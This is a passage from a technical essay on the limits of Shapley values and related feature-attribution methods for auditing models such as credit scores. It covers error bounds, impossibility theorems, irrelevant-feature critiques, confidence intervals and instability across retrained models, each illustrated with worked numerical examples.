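If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a constant output of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. A constant ignores every feature, so a bound above 0.25 gives no information about any particular feature. With 20 features and an average attribution of 0.001, the bound is 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, which is above that threshold.

The table shows how small the average must be for the bound to fall below 0.25, and for it to guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1.

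| Number of features | Bound below 0.25 | Error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.000625 | 0.000025 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.000004 |

For KernelSHAP, these limits apply to ε + η, so the sampling error must be tiny as well.

Much of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces squares with absolute values. Suppose one of a model's 20 features has an attribution of about 0.001 in every row. Its mean square is one millionth, so the bound before the last step is 0.0004, which guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.02. If the attribution is instead 1 in one row out of 1,000 and zero in the rest, the mean absolute attribution is the same, but the mean square is 0.001 and the bound is still 0.4. An auditor can tell these cases apart by reporting the mean squared attribution. *Statistical Inference and Learning for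 Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists it and the mean absolute attribution as the two most common global scores.

The factor d² is also larger than necessary for most models. It is needed only when a feature acts entirely through an interaction of all *d* features. If no interaction involves more than *k* features, k² can replace d². A sum of decision trees that each use at most three features therefore has a factor of 9, however many features the model has. In an additive model the factor is 1, and the mean squared attribution equals the smallest possible error.

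### Shuffled rows and real people

Theorem 11 limits the error on shuffled data, which can be very different from the error on real people. Suppose a model has eleven features, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first, x₁, is independent of the others, and the other ten are always equal to one another in the real data. The model outputs x₁ if those ten are equal and 0 otherwise, so its output for every real person is x₁.

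After shuffling, all ten features agree in only 2 of every 1,024 rows on average, so the mean absolute attribution of x₁ is about 0.001. As the theorem implies, a function that ignores x₁ can match the model closely on the shuffled data, with a mean squared error of about 0.0005. On real people, the error of any such function is at least 0.25. Without shuffling, the mean absolute attribution of x₁ is 0.30, so the repair can hide a feature that the ordinary calculation reveals.

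This example does not contradict Theorem 6, because the shuffled attributions of x₁ are not exactly zero. When the average is small but not zero, the auditor needs to know how much shuffling changed the data. If no combination of feature values is more than C times as common among real people as in the shuffled rows, the error on real people is at most C times the error on shuffled rows. In this example C is 512, so an error of 0.0005 on shuffled rows can correspond to an error of 0.25 on real people. When many features are strongly correlated, C can be too large for the bound to be useful.

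An auditor who can query the model has a more direct test. For each row, the auditor replaces only the feature being tested with its value from another row chosen at random, and records how much the output changes. On shuffled data, half the mean squared change equals the smallest possible error without the feature. The calculation has no factor of d² and takes two queries per row. The auditor can also run the test on real people. In the eleven-feature example, it would change the output by 1 for half of them, and each such change is a responsive pair.

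Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to give a sound basis to the existing practice of using Shapley values to eliminate features. They do not recommend Shapley values as a first choice for this, and they state that better methods exist.

### Unused and redundant features

A lender deciding which data to stop collecting, unlike an auditor, wants to know whether a feature is redundant, meaning that the other features already contain its information about the outcome. Zheng and Raskutti give an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. The three features' Shapley values for predictive contribution are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. X₁ and X₂ have positive values even though neither adds information about the outcome once X₃ is known.

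The leave-one-covariate-out method (LOCO) tests for redundancy by comparing prediction errors with and without a feature. Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, takes the smallest of the contributions that Shapley values average. In the example, this gives 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap correctly keeps only X₃.

MinShap assumes that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features will also add nothing to any larger set. This assumption rules out cases where features are informative only in combination. For example, if the outcome depends on whether two independent coin flips match, neither flip predicts anything alone, so MinShap would give both a score of zero and discard them. None of these methods establishes whether the model uses a feature, because a model can rely on a feature that is redundant in the data.

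### Restricting queries to valid inputs

An auditor can try to keep unrealistic inputs out of the calculation instead of adding them to the average. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that detect attacks on computer networks. Network data follow strict rules. For example, the largest packet in a connection can't be smaller than the average packet, and a connection that doesn't use the TCP protocol can't have TCP flags.

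Their theorem concerns the set of inputs that satisfy all the declared rules. If an attribution method queries only inputs in this set, and two models give the same output for every such query, the method must return the same attributions for both. This is because the first outputs match, so the method makes the same next query for both models, and so on until the end. But if the output for an invalid input can affect the result, models that behave identically on valid inputs may receive different attributions. For methods that use slopes, the models must also have the same slopes at the valid inputs, which equal outputs don't ensure.

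In the four-applicant example, a second lender could use the score 0.5 + 0.1x₁ for every combination, including the corners. Each real applicant would get the same score from both lenders, yet ordinary Shapley values would attribute all the differences in score to x₂ for the first lender and to x₁ for the second. A method that used only the four real combinations would have to give the same attributions for both lenders.

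Even with this consistency, a zero attribution does not establish that the model leaves a feature unused. The equal-split rule satisfies the theorem because it queries the model only at the applicant and the reference, but its attributions do not depend on how the model uses each feature. Like observational Shapley values, a confined method also cannot distinguish a model that uses sex from one that uses an exact copy of it.

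For KernelSHAP, El-Mahmoud and colleagues mix the explained input with a reference input as usual, then repair any mixture that breaks the rules before querying the model. A repair can alter several features at once. For example, if the mixture changes the protocol from TCP to another, the repair sets the TCP flags to zero. This changes the output of a model that reads only the flags, so the protocol can get credit even though the model ignores it. For the versions of SHAP designed for trees and neural networks, they changed the reference inputs but did not repair the mixtures.

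Tests of the approach covered four datasets and three types of model. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores on altered copies of an input, changed the most. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME chose the same top features on every run. With the new sampling and repairs, the overlap between runs averaged only 0.575. The correlation between LIME's attributions and the effects of replacing top features with their averages changed sign in five of the twelve combinations.

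For Shapley values, the same correlation barely changed. For the neural network, it averaged 0.63 across the four datasets with the ordinary method and 0.62 with the new one. This is weak evidence that invalid queries did little harm, because replacing features with their averages can also break the rules, and the researchers did not measure how often either method broke them.

They also used mean absolute attributions to drop features, but checked the model's accuracy as they went and stopped when it fell by more than a set amount. Using their version of Shapley values for the neural network, they removed 85 per cent of the inputs. Four types of classifier retrained on the remaining inputs lost a median of 0.68 percentage points on a standard accuracy score. The accuracy checks, rather than the small averages, justified removing those inputs.

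Rules also exclude only the inputs that someone thought to prohibit. In the four-applicant example, a rule that each feature must be −1, 0 or 1 would admit all nine combinations, including the corners that made the attribution of x₁ zero. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish among inputs that satisfy the rules, inputs that resemble observed data, and inputs that a real network connection could produce, but their experiments enforce only the rules.

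## Whether attributions that sum to the output are faithful to the model

Suppose a lender's approval score depends on one feature, x, the credit an applicant uses in thousands of dollars. Using some credit helps the applicant, but using a lot counts against them:

f(x) = 3x − x²

The score rises until x = 1.5 and then falls. The reference applicant uses no credit and scores 0. An applicant at x = 2 scores 2, and because there is only one feature, the sum rule requires its attribution to be +2. But the slope at x = 2 is 3 − 2x = −1, so using slightly more credit would lower the score. The +2 correctly compares this applicant with one who uses no credit, but it is a bad guide to what a small increase would do.

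Averaging over applicants does not help. For every applicant with x between 1.5 and 3, the attribution is positive and the slope is negative. If applicants are spread evenly over that range, the average attribution is +1.5 and the average slope is −1.5. A second lender with the score ⅔x would have the same average attribution for these applicants, although its score rises with x everywhere.

### Attributions as evidence in a test

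Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise at any input for any method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. They treat the user of an attribution as someone testing how the output responds when one feature moves by at most δ from its present value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and the only evidence is the list of attributions for one input. A decision rule turns that list into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

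Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Guessing always produces a total of 1, and according to the main result, Theorem 3.3, attributions cannot beat it:

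specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the feature can take any value in an interval extending beyond the neighbourhood being tested, and that some reference inputs fall in the part of the interval outside that neighbourhood. Training data used as a reference will usually satisfy this, and so will an all-zeros reference if the applicant's value for the feature is not close to zero.

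The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave as either hypothesis describes inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation function can reproduce any such shape if they are large enough. Linear models cannot, because their slope is the same near the applicant as everywhere else.

### How the proof works

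The proof constructs two models that the user can't tell apart from their attributions. Both depend on a single feature, but near the applicant one model's output rises with that feature and the other's falls. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is the output at the applicant's value minus the average output over the reference inputs. Changing a model's slope away from the applicant changes this average but not the model's behaviour near the applicant, so the attribution can take any value. Bilodeau and colleagues set it to zero in both models. The decision rule then receives the same list of zeros for both and rejects with the same probability, *h*. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − *h* and its sensitivity at most *h*, which gives the bound.

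In the lender example, the models x and 3x − x² both output 0 at the reference and 2 at x = 2, so both receive an attribution of +2 even though their slopes there are +1 and −1. Models that behave identically near the applicant can also receive different attributions. If the second lender kept 3x − x² for everyone above x = 1 but gave people with no credit, the reference, a score of 5, the attribution at x = 2 would change from +2 to −3.

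This result does not depend on interactions between features, because the models in the proof are additive. All complete and linear methods must give the same attributions for such models. Agreement between Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore does not assure an auditor that either method predicts the effect of a change.

A model's slope at the applicant's own values shows how changing a feature would affect the output if the change is small enough, though how small depends on the model. Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail to show this however small the change is, because they also depend on outputs at distant reference inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof covers interventional Shapley values. They expect a similar result for observational Shapley values but leave it to future work because it would need a different proof.

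Other theorems set different limits on attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven on methods whose attributions vary continuously with the input. Such methods can point people in the wrong direction near a decision boundary, where the right direction switches. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about rankings of correlated features.

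### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not show that attributions mislead often, so Bilodeau and colleagues consider a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1 with reference inputs for which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1. For more than a quarter of these models, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs.

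For example, with n = 2 and reference inputs of −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31 per cent of the time.

The result also requires the reference inputs to average zero, a condition that the proof uses but the proposition omits. With a single reference of 0.8, the average of x² is still 0.64, but the attribution becomes 0.36*a* − 0.2. The signs then differ only when *a* is between 0.50 and 0.56, or about 2 per cent of the time. The closer the reference is to the input, the more the attribution behaves like a slope.

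### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem also doesn't rule out that ordinary training produces models for which attributions work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit approvals, and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seed, and took 20 test examples.

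They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. This gave them the right answers to two questions. The recourse question was whether raising the feature produces a higher average output than lowering it. The spurious-feature question was whether the output is sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80 per cent of a comparison sample. They then tried to answer the first question from the attribution and the second from its size, using 40 different cut-offs.

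SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, three simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: the gradient, the gradient averaged over slightly altered inputs, and LIME. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The recourse result depends partly on how the experiment interprets attributions. In a linear model with a positive weight *w*, a feature's Shapley value is *w*(x − average), which is negative for everyone below the average, even though raising the feature would raise everyone's score. A cut-off on the attribution alone would therefore do little better than chance on a linear model, but dividing the attribution by x − average would recover the weight exactly. This may also be why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum than when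 it was the average, since nobody is below the minimum and so, in a linear model, no attribution has the opposite sign from its feature's weight.

The experiment is still a fair test of a common practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that used attributions this way to decide which features to adjust for fairness, including *FairCanary* by Ghosh and colleagues. The spurious-feature results are stronger evidence because that test used only the size of the attribution, not its sign.

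### Zero read as no effect

Bilodeau and colleagues take their main practical example from a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. Trials admit only patients who meet eligibility criteria, and the study used Shapley values to estimate how each criterion affected the hazard ratio, a measure of how well the treatment prolongs survival. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio. If that were wrong, a trial might drop a criterion that does affect it.

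The theorem applies to features with a continuous range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It does not quite cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or does not. The same limit matters for audits, because datasets often code sex as 0 or 1. In an additive model, an auditor who knows the reference can tell from a two-valued feature's attribution what effect switching it would have.

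Interactions can still produce a misleading attribution of zero, because a feature's effects can cancel when they are averaged over the orders in which features are added. Suppose a trial has two criteria, an age limit and a blood test. Adding the age limit first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1, but adding it after the blood test raises the ratio by 0.1. The age limit's Shapley value is therefore zero, even though removing it from the full trial would lower the ratio by 0.1.

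The opposite inference is safer because interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients give zero to any feature the model ignores (the null-player axiom). If either method gives a feature an exactly computed non-zero attribution, the model must respond to that feature somewhere. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns behaviour near one input, because the feature may have no effect near the applicant and matter only far away, between the applicant and the reference.

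### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. They analyse a simple version of this approach for the spurious-feature question. The user draws random values of the features within the range of interest, runs the model on each, and reports sensitivity if any output changes. This test never gives a false positive, because the user reports sensitivity only after seeing an output change.

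To know how many runs are enough, the user needs a limit on how fast the output can change. In one example, the features are ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark. The pixels can change by up to 5 per cent, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 1 per cent in the output. The output can't change faster than the pixels do, so if it has changed by 1 per cent at some point, it still differs from its original value everywhere within 1 per cent of that point. For one pixel, this stretch covers 2 per cent of a 5 per cent range, so a random try lands in it with probability 0.4. For ten pixels, the probability is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

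Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs will detect the change with probability above 90 per cent, and their formula gives about 22,000. But the formula assumes that the whole stretch fits inside the range. If the output changes most when every pixel is at the end of its range, half the stretch is cut off for each pixel, and the number of runs needed rises sharply.

| Features changed together | Runs for 90% detection, largest change inside the range | Runs for 90% detection, largest change in a corner |
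|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million |

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this exponential growth without assuming more about the model. The first row often matters most to an auditor. Under these assumptions, checking whether a lender's score responds to small changes in one feature takes at most 11 runs per applicant, or 110,000 for 10,000 applicants. If the feature is sex, coded 0 or 1, one extra run per applicant is enough.

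Direct queries require access to the model, and changing one feature alone can create an applicant who could not exist. An auditor can test the effect of removing a whole ten-pixel watermark with one edited image, but needs far more runs to rule out every possible combination of small changes.

### One input and the whole population

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the attributions for one input, but an auditor usually has attributions for thousands. With a single feature, each attribution is f(x) minus a constant, so the attributions at every input reproduce the model's curve apart from a vertical shift. In the lender's case, plotting the attributions against x gives a line that falls from 2.25 at x = 1.5 to 0 at x = 3. The plot shows the correct direction, but the average attribution of +1.5 does not. The same holds for each feature of an additive model.

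The plot can also mislead when features interact. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, the reference is (0, 0), and every applicant has x₂ = 3 − x₁. Each applicant's score is then 3x₁ − x₁², as before, and Shapley values give half of it to each feature. Between 1.5 and 3, the attributions of x₁ fall as x₁ rises, but only because applicants with a higher x₁ have a lower x₂. Raising x₁ alone would increase the score of every applicant between those limits, because x₂ is positive.

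The theorem also concerns the effect of changing a feature, whereas an auditor who splits a gap between groups may only want to account for the existing difference. Suppose the score is again 3x − x², where x is credit use, and everyone in group A has x = 0.5 while everyone in group B has x = 3. The groups score 1.25 and 0. Credit use is the only feature, so it accounts for the whole gap of 1.25, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that.

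This share could mislead an auditor who uses it to plan a remedy, because a share of 1.25 does not imply that half the adjustment removes half the gap. Giving group B the same credit use as group A would close the gap, but halving the difference in credit use, by moving group B to x = 1.75, would raise group B's score to 2.19 and put it 0.94 ahead.

### Irrelevant features with large attributions

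João Marques-Silva and colleagues use formal logic to criticise Shapley values. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, the kind of set that Biradar and colleagues' indices count.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features and four equally common combinations of values. The table shows the model's output for each combination.

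| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the applicant at (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 0.75, which becomes 1 if only x₁ is known and 1.25 if only x₂ is known. Feature x₁ therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant feature, x₂, gets the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

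Anyone who took the zero for x₁ to mean that x₁ did not matter to this applicant would clearly be wrong. Switching x₁ alone changes the output from 1 to 1.5, while switching x₂ alone does not change it. The 0.25 for x₂ is easier to defend, because the model does use x₂ when x₁ = 0, and someone who knew only that x₂ = 1 would be right to expect an above-average output.

How serious this is depends on what counts as misleading. The group's overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), defines scores as misleading if they give zero to a relevant feature or a nonzero score to an irrelevant one. By that standard, the examples prove that Shapley values do not measure relevance to a single output, but not that the values fail to divide the difference between that output and the average.

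In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), the same three researchers construct a version of the table in which the irrelevant feature's attribution can be arbitrarily large while the relevant feature's stays at zero. They prove that for any number of features from four up, there is a yes-or-no classifier that gives its largest attribution to an irrelevant feature. They also find examples among smooth models, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output or on treating categories as numbers.

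These proofs establish that such models exist but not how common the problem is. The nearest thing to a count comes from six small decision trees that the group had built earlier as counterexamples. The SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the trees' 112 possible inputs.

In the two-feature example, the mean absolute attribution over all four applicants is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so an auditor who looks at everyone no longer sees a zero. The features are independent and the applicants cover every combination, so by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem, a feature that the model uses must have a nonzero attribution for at least one applicant.

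Other researchers have taken up the critique. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance scores among the known limitations of Shapley attributions. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks and suggests addressing them with other measures derived from the Shapley value.

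### A corrected score with a different total

Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that Shapley values divide, and they keep the Shapley formula itself. Their correction replaces the expected output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

In the example, x₁ alone is sufficient and x₂ alone is not, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. The researchers prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, including some based on the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power.

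Numerical outputs require a tolerance, because two outputs that differ slightly should count as the same. In the example, any tolerance below 0.5 gives corrected scores of 1 and 0. At a tolerance of 0.5, an output of 1.5 counts as the same as 1, so x₂ alone becomes sufficient too, and each feature gets ½. An auditor would have to justify the tolerance as carefully as a reference input.

Sufficiency is also hard to check because it is a claim about every possible value of the other features. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, which in practice means very slow in the worst case, even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, avoid this by checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. Their program, nuSHAP, treats a set of features as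 sufficient if no input in the sample has similar values for those features but a different output. They acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but perhaps not for the model. If the sample contains few inputs similar to the applicant, a set can pass only because the sample lacks a counterexample.

The researchers compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the first few places. The average overlap was 0.84 on a four-feature dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on the Adult census data, 0.05 on an insurance dataset with 85 features and zero on images of digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. But the experiment compares two scores that measure different things, and it has no independent standard of which features matter. Low overlap would be expected if both programs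 worked as designed. The researchers also find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1, but the weights on five places add up to only 0.97, which is both the highest overlap possible and the highest they report.

A more basic drawback for a population audit is that the corrected scores cannot divide a gap between groups among the features. The full set of features is always sufficient and the empty set never is, at least if the model's output varies by more than the tolerance for every applicant. Each person's corrected scores therefore sum to 1, whatever the model's output. The average scores for women and for men also sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to zero, however large the gap in the model's average output. An auditor can still use the corrected scores to examine which features were decisive for individual applicants, and how often.

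## Sampling error, retrained models and outside checks

When an auditor divides a group gap among features, each feature's share is an estimate, even if the shares add up exactly to the gap. The auditor usually works from samples of people and reference inputs, and a program approximates the Shapley values or integrated gradients. Errors from any of these sources can shift credit between features without changing the total.

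### Errors that leave the total exact

In the invented lender's table, women's risk scores average 0.08 above men's, and late payments account for 0.06 of that. If those figures came from a sample of 100 women and 100 men, another sample of 200 would produce a different gap and different shares, though the shares would still sum exactly to that sample's gap. An audit of every applicant from last year has no sampling error as a description of last year, but it has some if the auditor applies the result to future applicants.

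Sampling the reference inputs can cause error even when sampling the applicants causes none. The earlier lender approves only applicants with both a clean credit record and a completed form. Group B lacks only the clean record, so the gap is exactly 1 in any sample. Suppose the auditor draws 25 reference inputs from a wider population in which half the people completed the form. The credit record's share of the gap is (1 + r)/2, where r is the proportion of completed forms among the 25. The share averages 0.75, but about one set of references in twenty will put it below 0.65 or above 0.85. Adding more applicants does not reduce this error, because the auditor compares all of them with the same 25 inputs. The error disappears in an additive model, because the reference cancels when the groups are compared.

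Approximation is hard to avoid because exact Shapley values can require the model's output for every combination of features. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that sample the combinations instead. For a wide family of these methods, the main part of the mean squared error is a variance divided by the number of sampled combinations, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples.

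A program can make attributions sum exactly to the right total no matter how few feature combinations it samples. In *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) usually compute Shapley values exactly for up to 12 features and sample combinations when there are more. Their version of KernelSHAP requires the fitted attributions to sum to the right total, and they match it to machine precision.

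Attributions can sum exactly to a model's output and still be wrong, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a model scores an applicant 1 if they have both a short credit history and high credit use, and 0 otherwise. The file also contains an application number, which the model ignores. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the program samples only two combinations, credit history alone and credit use alone. Both give a score of 0, so the best fit assigns 0 to each of these features. The attributions must sum to 1, so the application number gets the whole 1. Real calculations use far more combinations and have smaller errors, but their totals are exact in the same way.

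Programs that compute integrated gradients approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If they do not adjust the result, a wrong total reveals an error, but errors can also cancel and leave the total correct. For the model x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the correct attributions are +1 and −1, which sum to 0. With four equal steps and the slope measured at the end of each, the program returns +1.25 and −1.25, which also sum to 0.

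### Confidence intervals for a share

If the attributions are exact and the reference inputs are fixed, a feature's share is just a difference between two averages. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

share ± 1.96 × √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions within a group and n is the number of people sampled from it. With 100 women, 100 men and a standard deviation of 0.10 for every feature, the margin is 0.028. The interval for late payments runs from 0.032 to 0.088. The interval for years in the job runs from −0.038 to 0.018, so the auditor cannot tell whether that share is positive or negative.

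Merrick and Taly give one interval that covers error from both the choice of references and the approximation. For one person's attributions, they repeatedly draw a reference input together with a random order of features, then compute the interval from the spread of the results. An auditor can extend this to a gap between groups. Each draw takes one person from group A, one from group B and a random order of features, changes the second person's features to the first person's in that order, and records how much each change moves the score. The average change for a feature estimates its share of the gap in a direct comparison of the groups. If every draw uses new people, the standard deviation of a feature's changes divided by the square root of the number of draws gives a standard error that covers the sampling of people, the choice of references and the approximation. If the auditor has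 to reuse people, it is safer to bootstrap by resampling the people within each group, rebuilding the reference set from them and repeating the whole calculation.

Some published intervals leave out the error from sampling people. *SHAP@k* (2023) runs a simulation T times for a feature and reports the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. This interval measures only the simulation error in one person's attribution, which can shrink almost to zero while the error from sampling people stays large. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018), which divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs, separates sampling error from the error of using a stand-in that takes less compute than the model. Watson's audit of COMPAS would need estimates of both errors, because resampling defendants does not measure how much the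 random forest differs from COMPAS.

Auditors should also allow for the number of features. If 20 features all have true shares of zero, on average one of their 95 per cent intervals will exclude zero. Using 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the chance of any false finding to about 5 per cent. To compare two features, the auditor needs an interval for the difference between their shares, because the sum rule links their errors. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that if two features' attributions have a fixed total, an error that raises one lowers the other, so the variance of their difference is twice what it would be with independent errors.

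Mean absolute attributions need different methods. Whitehouse and colleagues derive intervals for them, but their target is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which a trained model only estimates. Using the model's attributions directly gives invalid intervals unless the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is too fast for flexible models. They therefore add correction terms. The absolute value also has a kink at zero, which makes the problem harder. They replace it with a smooth curve and show how closely the curve must follow the absolute value for the intervals to remain valid.

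An auditor of one fixed model avoids the first difficulty but still faces the kink in the absolute value at zero. Suppose a feature's true attribution is zero for everyone, and approximation adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. As the sample grows, the signed average approaches zero, but the mean absolute attribution approaches 0.04. For the mean squared attribution, the auditor can compute each person's attribution twice with independent samples, multiply the two estimates, and average the products across people. The errors then cancel if they average zero.

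### Errors that differ between groups

Random errors in signed attributions average out over many people, but systematic errors remain, and they distort the shares whenever the errors differ between groups. For example, an approximation might be accurate for men but, for women, move an average of 0.02 of attribution from late payments to credit use.

| | Correct share of the gap | Reported share |
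|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Credit in use | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Years in job | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sum | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The auditor would now name credit use as the main source of the gap. Sampling more women would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. If the same error affected men, it would cancel out in the subtraction.

The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities, and it lists a mismatch between explanation and model as one of three ways explanations become unequal. Its evidence for the first claim is weak, because it cites Begley and colleagues, whose experiments on census data did not compare the accuracy of explanations between groups.

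We still have good reason to expect such errors from fast explanation software. To save time, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* trains a second model to predict the attributions directly. Training minimises the second model's average error over the data, so a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data has only 5 per cent of the weight. The predicted attributions obey the sum rule by construction, even when they are wrong. For interventional Shapley values, the second model picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation about 80 per cent of the time.

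An auditor can test for this bias by recomputing the attributions much more precisely for a random subsample of each group. Subtracting the average error for each feature and group from the reported averages then removes most of the bias.

### Rankings across retrained models

Even exact attributions describe only one model. If the lender retrains it on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may be just as accurate but rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

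This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, and the proof holds whether or not the attributions sum to the output.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose income has a larger attribution than debt in one model and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above debt. If the ranking is stable, it also places income above debt for the second model. But a faithful ranking of the second model places debt above income, which is a contradiction. The paper also gives conditions under which retraining will produce such a pair of models, chiefly that the two features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training method treats them alike.

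An auditor examining a deployed model needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, but the ranking doesn't have to be stable. It does have to be stable if the auditor is reporting on the lender's method or on a model that the lender retrains every month.

Experiments on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features show that correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 per cent. Of the 435 pairs, 162 swapped more than a tenth of the time. That number fell to 102 when the researchers kept the training and test data fixed and changed only the seed.

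They also compared retraining with the error from sampling reference inputs, using neural networks and KernelSHAP.

| What changed | Pairs that swapped more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|
| The 50 reference inputs, with one network | 47 of 435 |
| The 200 reference inputs, with one network | 18 of 435 |
| The network, retrained 20 times | 380 of 435 |

A confidence interval for one network would cover the variation in the first two rows and miss the much larger variation in the last.

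The paper applies its theorem to fairness audits. It claims that if a proxy for a protected attribute and a harmless feature are collinear and similarly important, an audit of a single model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half, so two audits disagree half the time. This is too strong, because similarly important features can still differ somewhat in importance. By the paper's formula, if the average difference in importance equals its standard deviation across models, the more important feature ranks higher in 84 per cent of them.

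The two audits would also have to examine separately trained models, because two auditors of the same deployed model should agree, apart from estimation error. The paper says the result depends on the seed rather than on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute, but the seed can change that reliance. One trained model may use the proxy while another uses the other feature, and a regulator concerned with disparate treatment would want to know which model the lender deployed.

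### Averages over equally accurate models

The paper proposes averaging the mean absolute attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the difference is too small to trust. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced swaps to below 1 per cent. For the most unstable pair in the cancer data, it reduced them only from 45 to 30 per cent. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had only 50, so they had no second average to compare with the first.

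Averaging also changes what the attributions describe. Suppose one lender's model uses only sex and another's uses only a feature that exactly duplicates sex. Averaging their interventional Shapley values assigns half the gap to sex, which is wrong for both models. The averaged values still sum exactly to the gap because they correctly describe a third model, which averages the outputs of the two and which neither lender uses.

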